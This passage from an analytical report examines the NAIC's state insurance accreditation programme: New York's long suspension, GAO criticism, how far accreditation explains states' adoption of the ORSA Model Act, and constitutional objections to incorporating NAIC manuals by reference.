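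The state had missed a deadline of 31 December 1992 to enact two model laws, one on managing general agents (outside firms that run part of an insurer's business) and one on the intermediaries who arrange reinsurance. Business Insurance (1993), a trade weekly, counted three missing laws, but Randall, citing the NAIC's proceedings, names these two, and GAO also counts two. The laws dealt with a real problem, since congressional investigators had listed overreliance on managing general agents and complex reinsurance among the common features of the insurers that failed in the 1980s.

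New York's insurance superintendent, Salvatore Curiale, asked legislators to enact the model laws required for accreditation, according to *Curiale Legislative Aims*. Guy Velella, who chaired the state Senate's insurance committee, blocked them there. He complained that the NAIC was usurping the state's authority, and introduced a bill to let New York retaliate against any state that applied the sanctions. He also wrote to the governor that the NAIC was trying "to strip this state of its credibility", so the suspension evidently bothered him even though he rejected its basis.

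The suspension seems to have done New York little other harm. Business Insurance expected almost no practical effect before the end of 1993, and from 1994 the state's insurers could use the exception for examinations in which an accredited state took part. New York remained a member of the NAIC, paid it $117,000 in 1993, and received services that the NAIC president estimated were worth about $1.2 million. The NAIC told Congress that New York had "an excellent department", and argued that suspending such a department showed how seriously the NAIC took its standards. That praise would have made it hard for other states to reject the department's reports as poor work.

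Size probably helped New York to hold out without accreditation. If other states had refused to accept its examinations, every state where its insurers did business would have had more work, and Velella's bill threatened to make refusal costly for those states' own insurers too. But a small state could also resist, and even get the standard changed, if it mattered enough to one part of the industry. Vermont failed at first to gain accreditation because the NAIC required states to regulate risk retention groups as ordinary property insurers, and Vermont regulated them as captives, a kind of company in which it specialised. It won accreditation in September 1995, after the NAIC suspended the requirement.

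By the time New York regained accreditation in September 2009, the main obstacle had changed. Eric Dinallo, who began the effort to regain it when he was superintendent, had told PropertyCasualty360 that a key reason for the state's absence was that it had no statute on risk-based capital until 2008. Risk-based capital rules tie the capital an insurer must hold to the risks it takes, and the NAIC had added that requirement during the 1990s. By 2009 New York may have been able to satisfy the older standards on agents and intermediaries through regulations or office practice.

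Insurance Journal's *New York Earns Accreditation by Insurance Commissioners’ Group* reports that Dinallo's successor, James Wrynn, attributed the decision to a commitment to protecting policyholders through solvency regulation. The NAIC's president, Roger Sevigny, welcomed New York's commitment to state-based regulation. AIG's near-collapse a year earlier had put state supervision under scrutiny in Washington, which may have made accreditation more attractive, though neither official gave this as a reason. For some fifteen years, the penalties for staying out did not persuade the legislature to act. It eventually passed the kind of law the NAIC wanted, so accreditation did produce uniformity in New York, but very late.

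### What the auditors found

GAO criticised the programme in three consecutive years. It supported the aim and agreed that the standards had encouraged some states to improve their laws. But it said in 1992 and 1993 that accreditation did not reliably separate effective departments from ineffective ones. The standards were vague and reviewers read them generously. Reviewers also looked mainly at whether a department had the necessary powers, not whether it used them, and often did not explain in their papers why a state had passed.

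Fogel testified in 1992 that one department had been accredited although it had not examined some of its largest insurers for eight to ten years. He also cited a department with no actuary and nobody qualified to check insurers' computer systems, and a state that had adopted the required law on insurance holding companies but let its commissioner waive almost all of it. The NAIC replied that strength in one area could make up for weakness in another, and that the state with the backlog was good at analysing the financial statements insurers filed.

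In June 1993 Fogel told the subcommittee that four states had received accreditation on condition that they pass another full review within a year. The NAIC had announced them as fully accredited without mentioning the condition. At the meeting where it suspended New York's accreditation, the NAIC had also considered withdrawing Florida's and Wisconsin's, but let both states keep theirs. GAO could not find out why, because the meeting was closed and the NAIC said nobody had taken minutes.

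A dispute over dividends shows why the words "substantially similar" mattered. An insurer that pays too much to its parent company may leave too little for policyholders. Regulators said this had happened before Baldwin-United failed. In 1986 the NAIC therefore changed its model law to require a commissioner's approval for any dividend above 10 per cent of the insurer's surplus or its yearly gain from operations, whichever was less. The old rule had used whichever was greater. For a life insurer with a surplus of $100 million and a gain of $30 million, the change lowered the threshold from $30 million to $10 million.

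In October 1991 the NAIC ruled that states must adopt the new wording exactly. After insurers, legislators and some regulators protested, it reversed itself and accepted eight alternatives. As of April 1993, 29 states still did not meet the strict rule, and eleven of them were already accredited. Six states that had the strict rule had switched to a weaker alternative or were considering one. Accreditation can therefore lead strict states to weaken their laws to the minimum as well as lead lax states to strengthen theirs, though either change may make state laws look more alike.

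The NAIC responded to some of the criticism. It improved its review papers, revised the scoring and added standards on how departments analyse and examine insurers. From 1996, reviewers looked more closely at how departments had used their powers since the last review. They also had to include troubled and failed companies in their samples if the state had any. The number of financial analysts in state departments rose from 165 in 1990 to 471 in 2000.

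### What fifty-three accredited departments prove

By mid-2001 the NAIC had suspended the accreditation of New York, Tennessee, Washington and West Virginia. Only the Tennessee and Washington suspensions resulted from the 99 on-site reviews that had come before the committee. West Virginia was suspended for not undergoing its five-year review on time. GAO mentions no revocations, and all four states are accredited today.

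States apply for accreditation when they expect to pass, and they can fix problems before the vote, so two failures in 99 reviews do not prove that reviewers are lenient. The Tennessee case is better evidence of leniency. Tennessee and Mississippi both gained accreditation in 1994, during a $200 million fraud that drained insurers in those and other states for about eight years, until May 1999.

Reviewers already knew about the fraud when they visited Tennessee in February 2000. In the part of the review on financial analysis, they gave the department 4.24 out of 5 for reporting serious problems but 1.54 for acting on them. Averaged with the other scores, these came to 2.98, just below the pass mark of 3.0, although three of the five reviewers' own scores averaged a pass. The committee suspended Tennessee's accreditation in March and reinstated it in September after a second visit. On that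 visit the reviewers found no serious problems at the companies they sampled, so the department automatically received a 4 for both reporting and action under the scoring rules. In Mississippi, where three of the failed insurers had been based, the review leader noted "no serious failing" in the analysis of one of them, and the state kept its accreditation.

GAO also found that nobody had reviewed how well either department vetted the buyers of insurance companies, although the fraud had depended on such purchases. It recommended in 2001 that the NAIC add this review to the accreditation programme. The NAIC generally agreed, but a state could not lose its accreditation for poor work on licensing and takeovers until 2022.

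GAO was much more positive about the laws themselves. In 1992, 31 states had not adopted a 1986 model regulation on life reinsurance, even though it was by then an accreditation standard. But by 2001 GAO credited the NAIC with "successfully engineering" the adoption of basic solvency rules in nearly every state, and GAO's *State Insurance Regulation* (2002) described considerable progress towards uniformity. Insurer failures also fell, from 276 in 1986–1992 to 109 in 1993–2000, though GAO thought several factors had probably contributed.

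The total of 53 accredited jurisdictions in January 2026 is therefore good evidence that state solvency laws have converged on a common minimum, but much weaker evidence that all 53 departments supervise insurers well. Some of that convergence came from lowering the minimum. Near-universal membership has also changed the incentive to stay accredited, because accreditation no longer distinguishes a good department from its neighbours, but a state that lost it now would stand out far more than New York did in 1993, when most other states were also unaccredited.

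## How the ORSA Model Act spread, and how much accreditation explains

By January 2026 all fifty states held NAIC accreditation, which requires a law substantially similar to the ORSA Model Act. But accreditation explains adoption only in the states that would otherwise have passed the Act much later or not at all. Enactment dates and what officials told legislators when the bills came up provide some evidence on this. Other NAIC models, some of which were not required for accreditation, offer a comparison.

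### From model law to standard, 2012 to 2018

At first the NAIC gave states a target date but no penalty for missing it. When it adopted the Act in September 2012, it expected every state to aim for an effective date of 1 January 2015, according to PropertyCasualty360's *ORSA feedback pilot project lands with little* (2012). The NAIC reports that insurers filed their first reports in 2015 and state regulators began reviewing them in 2016.

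The accreditation standard followed a slower timetable. InsureReinsure reported that at the NAIC's summer meeting in 2013, the F Committee voted unanimously to open a one-year comment period on the Act, starting 1 January 2014. Wink's *Industry Groups Expect Talks on International Issues, Accreditation, Cybersecurity at NAIC Spring* (2015) reports that the committee was still considering the standard in March 2015. *Own Risk Solvency Assessment (ORSA)*, by the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies (NAMIC), a trade association, gives 1 January 2018 as the deadline for states to enact the Act.

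The NAIC's own summary of the ORSA instead gives 2017 as the year the Act became an accreditation standard. The 2018 date is more likely to be right because it follows from the NAIC's normal procedure, under which a comment period in 2014 leads to votes in the summer and autumn of 2015 and an effective date of 1 January 2018. The committee was keeping to this timetable, since at the same 2013 meeting it approved revisions to the holding company models with effect from 1 January 2016. Perhaps the summary gives 2017 because that was the last year a legislature could act in time.

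States therefore faced a voluntary date in 2015 and a binding one in 2018. They had early notice of the binding date because the committee's plan was public less than a year after the NAIC adopted the Act.

### Which states acted when

Wyoming's ORSA law, *Wyo. Stat. § 26-51-107* (2014), took effect on 1 January 2015, the voluntary target date. The Academy of Insurance's *A Board's Guide to the NAICs Own Risk and Solvency Assessment Guidance* lists seven other states as adopters. The list is undated but omits Wyoming, so it probably describes the position before Wyoming's law passed.

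Other states took longer. Justia's *Section 27-29A-3* (2022) traces Alabama's law to an act of 2016, and the Utah Code's *Risk Management and Own Risk and Solvency Assessment Act* (2017) was passed in the last legislative session before the accreditation deadline. The table gives the dates for fifteen jurisdictions and is not a national count.

| Year of enactment | Jurisdictions | Running total |
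|---|---|---|
| Probably 2014 or earlier | California, Iowa, Maine, New Hampshire, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont | 7 |
| 2014 | Wyoming | 8 |
| 2015 | Michigan, Washington | 10 |
| 2016 | Alabama, Colorado | 12 |
| 2017 | Utah | 13 |
| 2020 | Puerto Rico | 14 |
| 2021 | New Mexico | 15 |

At least eight of the fifteen states, and probably a ninth, Washington, acted before the autumn of 2015, when the full NAIC membership was due to vote on the standard. Thirteen acted before the standard took effect. The fifteen are not a random sample, so these proportions may not hold nationally.

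Accreditation may have motivated even the states that passed the law before they had to, because a commissioner who expected the Act to become a standard had good reason to get it through early, while the legislature had time. Only the enactments before the summer of 2013 were clearly unaffected by the committee's announcement, and even those states knew that the NAIC had turned earlier solvency models into standards.

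The later enactments are more informative. Alabama, Colorado, Michigan, Utah and Washington all missed the 2015 target but passed the law before 2018. This is consistent with the penalty having mattered, but also with some legislatures needing a few more years to get to a technical bill.

Puerto Rico and New Mexico missed both dates. New Mexico's insurance superintendent used existing statutory powers to issue a rule, *Risk Management and Own Risk and Solvency Assessment* (2021), which took effect on 1 August 2021, three years and seven months after the 2018 deadline. Both jurisdictions were accredited in January 2026, so being late did them no lasting harm, and the deadline was less rigid than it looks on paper. They may have had few insurers large enough for the Act to cover, or the F Committee may have accepted some other arrangement in the meantime.

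### What legislators heard

The Colorado General Assembly stated its reason in the title of *Senate Bill 16-029* (2016), which concerns changes to insurance law "necessary to maintain accreditation" with the NAIC. The title also describes an ORSA law "in a form substantially similar to the NAIC model", which is the test for accreditation. The bill also gave the commissioner power to issue subpoenas and examine witnesses, which the title calls a required NAIC provision, so Colorado was evidently addressing several NAIC requirements at once.

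Washington State's insurance commissioner requested the bill, and the Washington State Legislature's *Final Bill Report* (2015) cites as background the 2008 financial crisis and the Act's place among the NAIC's accreditation requirements. The Act was probably not yet a requirement when the bill passed. The bill became chapter 17 of that year's laws, a low number that suggests it passed early in the session, and the F Committee had not finished with the standard in March. If so, legislators voted on the understanding that accreditation already depended on the Act, and the expected standard had some influence before it formally existed.

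These documents are the most direct evidence that accreditation mattered, but they record officials' arguments for the bills, and legislators may have voted for them for other reasons. A commissioner who wants a bill passed has a strong reason to mention accreditation, because it avoids a debate about whether the law is a good idea.

Washington's House passed the ORSA bill 97 to 0 and its Senate passed it 48 to 0. Michigan's Senate approved its version 38 to 0, according to MichiganVotes' *2015 Senate Bill 178 / Public Act 245* (2015). The unanimous votes suggest that legislators had almost nothing to lose by supporting the Act, which drew no visible opposition and applied to a few large companies that would file their reports in confidence.

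The Act met little resistance and might have passed without accreditation, which probably mainly affected its timing and the attention legislators gave it. No senator voted against the Michigan bill, yet it went to committee on 4 March 2015 and did not come out until 29 October. Bills like this rarely have active opponents or supporters, so a legislature can leave them for another year without political consequences. Accreditation gives the commissioner a deadline to cite.

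### Models that became standards later

The closest comparison to ORSA is the Corporate Governance Annual Disclosure (CGAD) model, under which insurers describe their governance practices in a yearly filing. Both models came out of the Solvency Modernization Initiative, the NAIC's review of solvency rules after the financial crisis, and under both, insurers file a confidential report with their lead state or home state.

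CGAD spread slowly while it was voluntary. Illinois Lawyer Now's *Corporate Governance Annual Disclosure* (2018) suggests that legislatures were slow to prioritize it because the NAIC had produced so many new filing requirements and because they also had to consider newer dangers such as cyber risk. Several regulators on the F Committee also doubted that it should become an accreditation standard, and at least one questioned whether another yearly filing was necessary, given the cost to insurers and the small benefit to consumers. The NAIC approved the standard anyway in December 2017, effective 1 January 2020, and Illinois Lawyer Now predicted more state action in 2018 as a result.

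This weakens the idea that a technical, confidential filing spreads by itself because legislators have so little to lose by passing it. CGAD was the same sort of law, and it lagged until the NAIC required it. The comparison is imperfect, because regulators seem to have liked ORSA more than CGAD, and because it relies on a prediction for 2018.

Amendments to the holding company model show a similar pattern. At the end of 2014 the NAIC amended the model to give state regulators authority to lead the supervision of international insurance groups. Only ten states had adopted the change by 17 November 2015, according to Willkie's *NAIC Report* (2015), a law firm's account of the meeting at which the NAIC opened the amendments for comment as a possible accreditation standard. Ten is not especially low, since eleven months is a short time for state legislatures. But most states had no international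 group to lead and no pressing need for the law. The NAIC still applied the standard to every state from 2020, reasoning that an acquisition could quickly change a state's role. To meet the standard, legislatures had to pass a law that many of them might never use, and they probably would not have done so promptly without accreditation.

The Standard Valuation Law, which governs the reserves that life insurers set aside for future claims, is the best counter-example. In 2009 the NAIC revised it to allow a new method of calculating reserves, known as principle-based reserving. In November 2015 Wisconsin became the 39th state to adopt the revisions, according to National Law Review's *2015 Wisconsin Act 90 Changes Numerous Insurance Provisions*. A regulation filed a year later in the Alabama Administrative Code gives the number as 45. The revisions did not become binding for accreditation until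 1 January 2020, and on the normal timetable the NAIC's members would not have voted on the standard until the autumn of 2017, after nearly every state had acted.

So accreditation is not necessary for a model law to spread across almost the whole country. But the valuation law had an unusual advantage, because the start date of its new valuation manual depended on how many states had enacted the law. The Alabama regulation sets the date at 1 January 2017 on that basis. Anyone who wanted the reform in one state therefore had a reason to lobby in the others. ORSA had no such trigger, so a state could start requiring reports from its own insurers whatever the others did.

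Some states may also have expected the valuation changes to become an accreditation standard, as Washington did with ORSA. If so, accreditation influenced some of the 45 states, and the case is a weaker counter-example than it appears.

### Models outside the programme

The NAIC's Insurance Data Security Model Law (#668) sets rules for protecting customers' data and responding to breaches. It has never been an accreditation standard. It was also more controversial among regulators than ORSA. Arkansas, New Mexico and Utah voted against the draft when an NAIC working group approved it in the summer of 2017, according to JD Supra's *NAIC Report*.

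Nearly four years later, adoption was still patchy. *Maine and North Dakota are latest states to adopt the NAIC data* (2021) describes the two states as joining "several" others, with bills pending in Hawaii, Idaho, Illinois, Iowa, Minnesota, Rhode Island and Wisconsin. Iowa and Rhode Island had been among the first to pass the ORSA Act, so their legislatures were capable of enacting an NAIC model quickly. Utah and New Mexico, by contrast, both adopted ORSA eventually, and Utah met the deadline.

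The data security law would probably have spread more slowly than ORSA even with the same incentive, so accreditation may not explain all of the difference. ORSA applies mainly to large insurers. The data security law covers insurers, agents and anyone else licensed by the insurance department, and many of these are small businesses that can complain to their state legislators.

The NAIC's bulletin on insurers' use of AI, adopted in December 2023, partly avoids this problem because a commissioner can issue it without going to the legislature. If legislatures were the only cause of delay in adopting NAIC texts, nearly every state should have issued the bulletin within a year or two.

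States adopted the NAIC's model bulletin on AI quickly at first, but adoption then slowed sharply. Byte Back's *States with NAIC AI Model* lists 23 states and the District of Columbia. Alaska was first, on 1 February 2024. Twelve jurisdictions had issued the bulletin by the end of June 2024 and another eight by the end of December, and Rhode Island followed in March 2025. In April 2026 the total was still only about half the states.

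Some of the remaining commissioners may prefer rules of their own, or see no need for a bulletin that mostly explains how existing law applies. Commissioners also disagree about whether the NAIC should go further and write a model law on AI, as Colorado's commissioner urged in August 2026. There is no penalty for not adopting the bulletin, so a commissioner who has doubts can wait, and about half of them seem to have done so. Waiting to adopt the ORSA model act, by contrast, put a department's accreditation at risk.

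### Reinsurance and the federal deadline

In 2019 the NAIC revised its models on credit for reinsurance, which set the conditions under which an insurer may take credit in its accounts for risks it passes to a reinsurer. The revisions implemented an agreement between the United States and the European Union, and they put states under two kinds of pressure at once.

One was accreditation, and the other was federal preemption, under which a state rule inconsistent with the agreement could lose its force. The NAIC set 1 September 2022 as the effective date, to match the end of the 60 months the agreement allowed for federal preemption decisions, and began enforcing the accreditation standard on 1 January 2023. States had about three years from the adoption of the revisions, compared with more than five for ORSA.

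All fifty states have since kept or renewed their accreditation, so presumably they now have rules that meet the standard. This is little evidence of how strongly accreditation influences states, because even a state that didn't care about the NAIC's approval had to act or risk losing control of the subject.

The case is more useful on wording. Accreditation required the usual "substantially similar" wording. But the Dodd-Frank Act, the federal financial reform law of 2010, requires state measures to be "consistent" with the agreement. The NAIC warned that this might be a stricter test, so it encouraged states to adopt the revisions in almost identical form. Accreditation can get every state to pass a law, but it allows the texts to differ.

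### Pressure from abroad

Several other explanations for ORSA's success have nothing to do with accreditation. The most common is international pressure. The idea came from abroad. NAMIC traces it to a 2005 British regime that required insurers to evaluate their own risks and report how much capital they thought they needed. The European Union later built it into Solvency II.

In 2010, the Financial Sector Assessment Program (FSAP), an international review that 29 major jurisdictions undergo every five years, found serious shortcomings in how US states supervised insurance groups. According to JD Supra's *Focus On International Standards*, the reviewers also urged the country to centralise and federalise insurance supervision further, which was unwelcome advice for state commissioners. Foley & Lardner reported that the NAIC expected the Act to satisfy European regulators too, but as of October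 2012 no foreign regulator had agreed to accept a US-format ORSA report, according to PropertyCasualty360.

International pressure explains well why the NAIC wrote the Act, but much less well why a state like Alabama passed it. Satisfying foreign reviewers benefits the whole country, or at least insurers with business abroad, and one more state makes little difference to the reviewers' verdict. The threat from Congress in the early 1990s was a weak motive for individual states for the same reason. The holding company amendments of 2014 also suggest that international pressure is not enough to make states adopt a law. They dealt directly with international groups but had only ten adopters after their first year.

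Foreign criticism probably gave the commissioners as a group a reason to want every state to adopt the law, and accreditation then set a deadline for each state.

### Insurers' consent

Insurers' attitude also mattered. While the NAIC was drafting the Act, NAMIC pushed for the premium thresholds and the confidentiality protections, and it got both. NAMIC then announced that it would not oppose the Act in any state where the law mirrored the model's language, kept its premium thresholds, and included all the confidentiality protections without significant deviation, and where companies remained free to describe their risk management in their own way.

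NAMIC's conditions are a substantial rival explanation for the uniformity of the text. A legislature could expect the mutual insurers to oppose a bill that lowered the model's thresholds or weakened its secrecy clause, but not one that copied the model. Accreditation puts pressure on states whose laws fall below the model's significant elements. NAMIC's conditions also put pressure on states that wanted to go further than the model.

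Insurers and regulators had reason to worry about variation. Soon after the NAIC's vote, Whittaker's *US Orsa marches on* described concern about whether states would apply the ORSA uniformly. Wink reported that by March 2015 states had been passing versions of the Act that handled confidential information differently, and that the American Insurance Association, another trade group, wanted better confidentiality language as a result. So the states did not simply copy the Act, even on confidentiality, the point insurers cared about most.

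The industry's consent also helps to explain the unanimous votes. It removed an obstacle but gave legislatures little reason to take up the Act. NAMIC's position, for example, was that it did "not oppose" the Act under the right conditions. Somebody still had to ask for the bill. In Washington the commissioner did, and accreditation was part of the case for it.

### A rough estimate

The comparisons allow a rough guess at how many states passed their ORSA law because of accreditation. The valuation law reached 45 states before its accreditation standard took effect. If ORSA would have spread as widely without a standard, accreditation accounts for about five states. About half the states have adopted the AI bulletin, with no penalty for those that don't. If ORSA would have spread only that far, accreditation accounts for about 25.

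The true number could lie outside this range. The valuation law gave its supporters a built-in reason to recruit more states, which suggests that five is too low. A bulletin is easier to adopt than a statute, so a voluntary ORSA law might have done worse than the bulletin. But insurers had negotiated and accepted the terms of the ORSA Act, which would lower the figure. The F Committee also tends to pick models that already have support, so any comparison between required and voluntary models will somewhat overstate the effect of accreditation. Separating these effects properly would take enactment dates for all the states across many models, and some measure of how much insurers and regulators wanted each model.

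Accreditation could still be important if the figure is nearer the low end, because the other states depend on a group's lead state to review its ORSA report and share it. If the lead state has no ORSA law, regulators elsewhere may have to obtain the report through another state where the group has an insurer, or do without it. Five states without the law could therefore matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on whether large groups had their lead regulators there.

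## The objection that a private association is writing state law

The NAIC drafted the ORSA Model Act and, through accreditation, also set the penalty for states that refused to pass it. New York's Guy Velella complained about this kind of arrangement in the 1990s, and so did the insurers' lawyer who called accreditation a "back door" form of legislation. Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argues in *Is U.S. Insurance Regulation Unconstitutional?* (2018) that the arrangement violates the separation of powers in every state constitution.

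The NAIC is a private corporation, and its voting members are executive officials whose job is to administer insurance law. According to the objection, accreditation makes the consequences of refusing an NAIC text so serious that legislatures have no realistic choice. Elected legislators therefore ratify rules they did not write, and some of those rules later change without their vote. Some steps in this argument are weaker than others, and its conclusion applies much better to some NAIC texts than to others.

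### A private body run by public officials

A government agency must ordinarily publish a draft of a regulation and invite comments. Schwarcz points out that no law requires the NAIC to do this, even when its documents have the force of law. Pinpoint Policy Institute (2025), an advocacy group that wants "America First insurance regulations", repeated this complaint, citing a Buckeye Institute report that found the NAIC lacks the notice and comment protections required of agencies and often makes major decisions in closed sessions.

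The NAIC does most of its drafting in the open, and not only for model laws and accreditation standards. It requires at least 30 days of public comment on any change to the ORSA Guidance Manual, which explains what an insurer's report should contain. In an emergency, two-thirds of the working group members present can waive the normal timetable, but not the comment period. Materials for a July 2026 meeting (NAIC, 2026) show the life insurers' trade association asking for more examples in a draft of the manual. The Buckeye Institute's criticism is therefore too broad, but Schwarcz is right on the narrower point that the NAIC wrote these procedures for itself and can rewrite them.

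The NAIC's defenders can also point out that public officials cast the votes. Governors appoint most insurance commissioners, and voters elect the others. Schwarcz answers that commissioners cannot provide independent oversight of an association they run. They may prefer complicated accounting rules, for example, because such rules make their expertise more valuable, discourage federal intervention, and give the NAIC more publications to sell. Schwarcz presents these mostly as possible motives, so they are weak evidence about how commissioners behave. The comparison with company accounting is more persuasive. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private body, writes accounting standards for American companies, but a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it. No comparable outside body reviews the NAIC's manuals.

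### How much choice a legislature has

Schwarcz argues that no insurer would base itself in an unaccredited state, because it would face repeated examinations elsewhere. He told a consumer federation's conference that the programme can coerce states into passing laws, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Critics Blast NAIC State-Accreditation Program as Unconstitutional* (2018).

This argument overstates the penalty for going without accreditation, at least historically. New York was unaccredited for years and seems to have suffered little harm. Randall's *Insurance Regulation in the United States* describes the pressure that led the NAIC to relax some standards in the 1990s. But no state has tested how the other forty-nine would respond if it left the program now.

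Statistical evidence also suggests that accreditation influences, but does not determine, which model laws legislatures adopt. *The market for model laws* (Alexander, Grace and Luo, 2025) found that states are more likely to adopt an NAIC model if accreditation requires it, or if the model is simple, recently amended, or distinct from their existing laws. It also found that states tend to follow others that are nearby or politically similar. These other factors would probably matter little if accreditation left legislatures no choice.

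A legislature that passes the ORSA Model Act under pressure has still voted for it. Its members could read the bill, hold hearings and amend it. They could also decline to pass it, which is the NAIC's basic reply to the charge of coercion. Legislators often enact bills that somebody else drafted. The complaint about pressure is a serious political one, since it concerns who sets the agenda and who bears the consequences of a refusal, but it does not show that the legislature gave away its power to make law, a charge that is much more plausible when the rules change after the vote.

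### The manual that updates itself

A statute can give legal force to a separate document by citing it, a technique called incorporation by reference. Legislators can read the document before they vote if the statute cites a particular edition, but a statute that cites whatever edition is current also gives legal force to future editions that have not yet been written.

The ORSA Model Act defines the ORSA Guidance Manual as "the current version" that the NAIC has adopted, "as amended from time to time". A change to the manual takes effect on 1 January of the year after the NAIC adopts it. The Act requires insurers to prepare their summary reports consistently with the manual. In a state that copied the definition, the NAIC can therefore change what insurers must report without a new vote in the legislature.

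The latest revision shows how quickly this can happen. On 11 June 2026, an NAIC subgroup met to discuss proposed changes to the manual, including a request that insurers show how much capital they allocate to each category of risk. On 14 August, the committee responsible for solvency rules approved its working groups' reports in a single unanimous motion, according to the NAIC's *Financial Condition (E) Committee August 14, 2026, Minutes* (2026). The attachments included the December 2026 edition of the manual. The chair, Nathan Houdek of Wisconsin, described such reports as technical and noncontroversial. The technical items would count as adopted unless NAIC members commented within ten days.

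On that schedule, the new edition takes effect on 1 January 2027, less than seven months after the June meeting. The 2020 revisions to the holding company models took five years to become binding for accreditation and required legislatures to act. The NAIC can defend its model laws by citing long comment periods, supermajority votes and each legislature's freedom to decline, but those safeguards mostly do not apply to the manual.

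Regulators reply that the manuals are too technical for this to matter. In summer 2017, Maine's insurance superintendent, Eric Cioppa, told a meeting of NCOIL, the state legislators' association, that the incorporated documents deal with accounting, actuarial and examination practices. He added that they are only guidance, that regulators could not base enforcement on them, and that each state decides how to treat them. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, reports the exchange in *NCOIL, NAIC on collision course over delegation authority*. It rejects this defence and calls the NAIC's role "shadow governance".

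For ORSA, Cioppa is partly right. The manual is mostly written in terms of what insurers "should" do, it lets them choose their own stress tests, and the fine specified in the Act is for filing late. But the statute requires insurers to follow the manual, and some revisions to it affect who must report and when. The 2025 edition clarified that a group's report should cover its captive insurers.

The same edition clarified when a growing insurer must file its first report. If an insurer crosses the premium threshold at the end of 2026, the Act gives it until the end of 2027 to comply, which could mean filing by then. Under the NAIC manual, the first report covers 2027 and is due by the end of 2028, unless the state has set its own filing date. This is a sensible reading of an unclear clause, but no legislature voted on it, and it may give the insurer another year.

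The objection is stronger for some of the NAIC's other manuals. Schwarcz notes that these determine how insurers value their assets and liabilities and calculate the capital they must hold. A change to these rules can force an insurer to raise money or stop paying dividends, whereas the ORSA manual sets no minimum capital.

### Indiana's fixed date

Indiana tried to recover some control. State Senator Travis Holdman, a past president of NCOIL, told the same 2017 meeting that the state was reviewing language that its laws had incorporated by reference since 1991. According to the R Street Institute, Holdman did not want to "pick a fight" with the NAIC but felt a "constitutional obligation" to check that nobody was using legislative power improperly.

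In 2018, Indiana's legislature defined the ORSA manual as the one that the NAIC had adopted and that was "in effect on January 1, 2018", according to LegalFix's *27-1-1.5-25. "Own Risk and Solvency Assessment Guidance Manual"; "ORSA Manual* (2019). A later copy of *Ind. Code § 27-1-1.5-25*, current through a 2024 act, has the same date, as does the 2026 text of the definition of the NAIC's accounting manual in Counsel Stack's *Indiana § 27-1-1.5-7* (2026).

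Indiana's commissioner can apply later amendments to the 2018 manual named in the definition after reporting them to the legislative council and the insurance committees of both houses, under another section of the same chapter in FindLaw's *Indiana Code Title 27. Insurance § 27-1-1.5-1* (2024). The legislature does not have to approve the amendments, and the commissioner does not have to wait for a response. The commissioner must also send the legislators a list of the year's amendments by 31 October. The department must keep every version of each document on its website, under Counsel Stack's *Indiana § 27-1-1.5-5* (2026).

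The department also uses this procedure for the accreditation programme. On 24 March 2022 the commissioner, Amy Beard, sent legislative leaders that year's edition of the NAIC's accreditation standards before applying it (Beard 2022, *Report of Update to the National Association of Insurance Commissioners Financial Regulation*). The list for 2025 includes the ORSA manual, the accounting manual and the instructions for calculating risk-based capital (Erickson 2025, *Annual Report of Amendments to the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC)*). The contents page for the accounting changes goes up to page 452. Legislators therefore know that the rules have changed, but few are likely to have read the changes.

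Indiana's procedure gives legislators notice but no veto, though they can pass a bill to reverse an amendment. The NAIC renewed the state's accreditation in August 2026, so the fixed date has evidently not been an obstacle. This is weak evidence against Schwarcz's claim that a department can be accredited only if state law automatically incorporates the NAIC's updates. The evidence would be stronger if Indiana's commissioner needed the legislature's permission to apply those updates.

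### What courts have decided

The closest precedent, *Protz v. Workers' Compensation Appeal Board*, comes from outside insurance. In June 2017, the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania struck down a scheme that incorporated American Medical Association standards into state law. R Street Institute reports that the court objected to the scope and duration of the authority the legislature had given a private body, and did not try to separate substantive changes from technical ones.

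R Street calls the Pennsylvania scheme "virtually identical" to the NAIC's, which overstates the similarity. Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner votes at the NAIC, and an ORSA report does not decide how much an injured worker receives. A court might find these differences important, or it might agree with Schwarcz that commissioners cannot oversee themselves. Pennsylvania was among the first states to pass the ORSA Model Act. If its statute uses the model's definition of the manual, the decision gives a challenger there a good starting point, but it does not bind courts in other states.

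Robert Williams, a Rutgers expert on state constitutions, gave NCOIL a more moderate test in spring 2017. According to R Street Institute's *At NCOIL, state lawmakers look to claw back power from NAIC*, Williams accepted that public bodies sometimes need outside experts on highly technical matters, but not on questions of policy. He was also concerned about legislatures committing themselves to future versions. His test is hard to apply because a single revision can involve both technical matters and policy, as the clarification on captives shows.

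The same R Street article reported that no court had tried such a case on insurance regulation. Broader research on delegation is of limited help in predicting the outcome. Postell (2021), in *The Myth of the State Nondelegation Doctrines*, complains that scholars use the term "nondelegation" for cases on related but different issues, including incorporation by reference. A state court that lets agencies write detailed regulations may therefore be much less tolerant of a private association's manual. Insurers are the most likely challengers, but winning could leave them with different rules in different states, so the lack of lawsuits is not surprising.

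### Uniformity and control

A legislature that froze the manual at one edition would keep control of the law, but its rules would fall behind those of other states. For ORSA, the damage might be small, because the Act lets an insurer satisfy one state with a substantially similar report that it has already given another, provided the information is comparable. Differences in accounting rules would cause more trouble. If Indiana used the 2018 rules and Ohio the 2026 rules, the same insurer could appear to have different amounts of capital in the two states. Automatic updating avoids this and lets regulators correct mistakes quickly, which would also be attractive for rules on frontier AI. But it gives the people who edit the manual some of the legislature's power.

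Most of the proposed reforms try to keep the speed of incorporation by reference while adding a check. Wink's *NCOIL Meeting to Address Concerns Over How the NAIC Adopts Insurance Regulations* (2017) quotes an industry speaker who wanted to keep the practice but limit it to technical changes. NCOIL's chief executive, Tom Considine, pointed to a Florida law under which a legislative committee reviews everything the state incorporates. State regulators were unenthusiastic about legislators overseeing such changes. The R Street Institute preferred that legislatures vote on the references again every session, so that new members would know what power they were giving up.

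A vote every session would give legislators real control, but it would also give each state a regular opportunity to diverge from the others, and most legislators would probably approve the list without reading it. Schwarcz proposes that the states use an interstate compact to create one independent body to review NAIC documents that have the force of law. One review would serve every participating state, which would preserve uniformity. But legislatures would have to give power to a second national body to supervise the first, and agree on who appoints its members.

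## How far the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois differ

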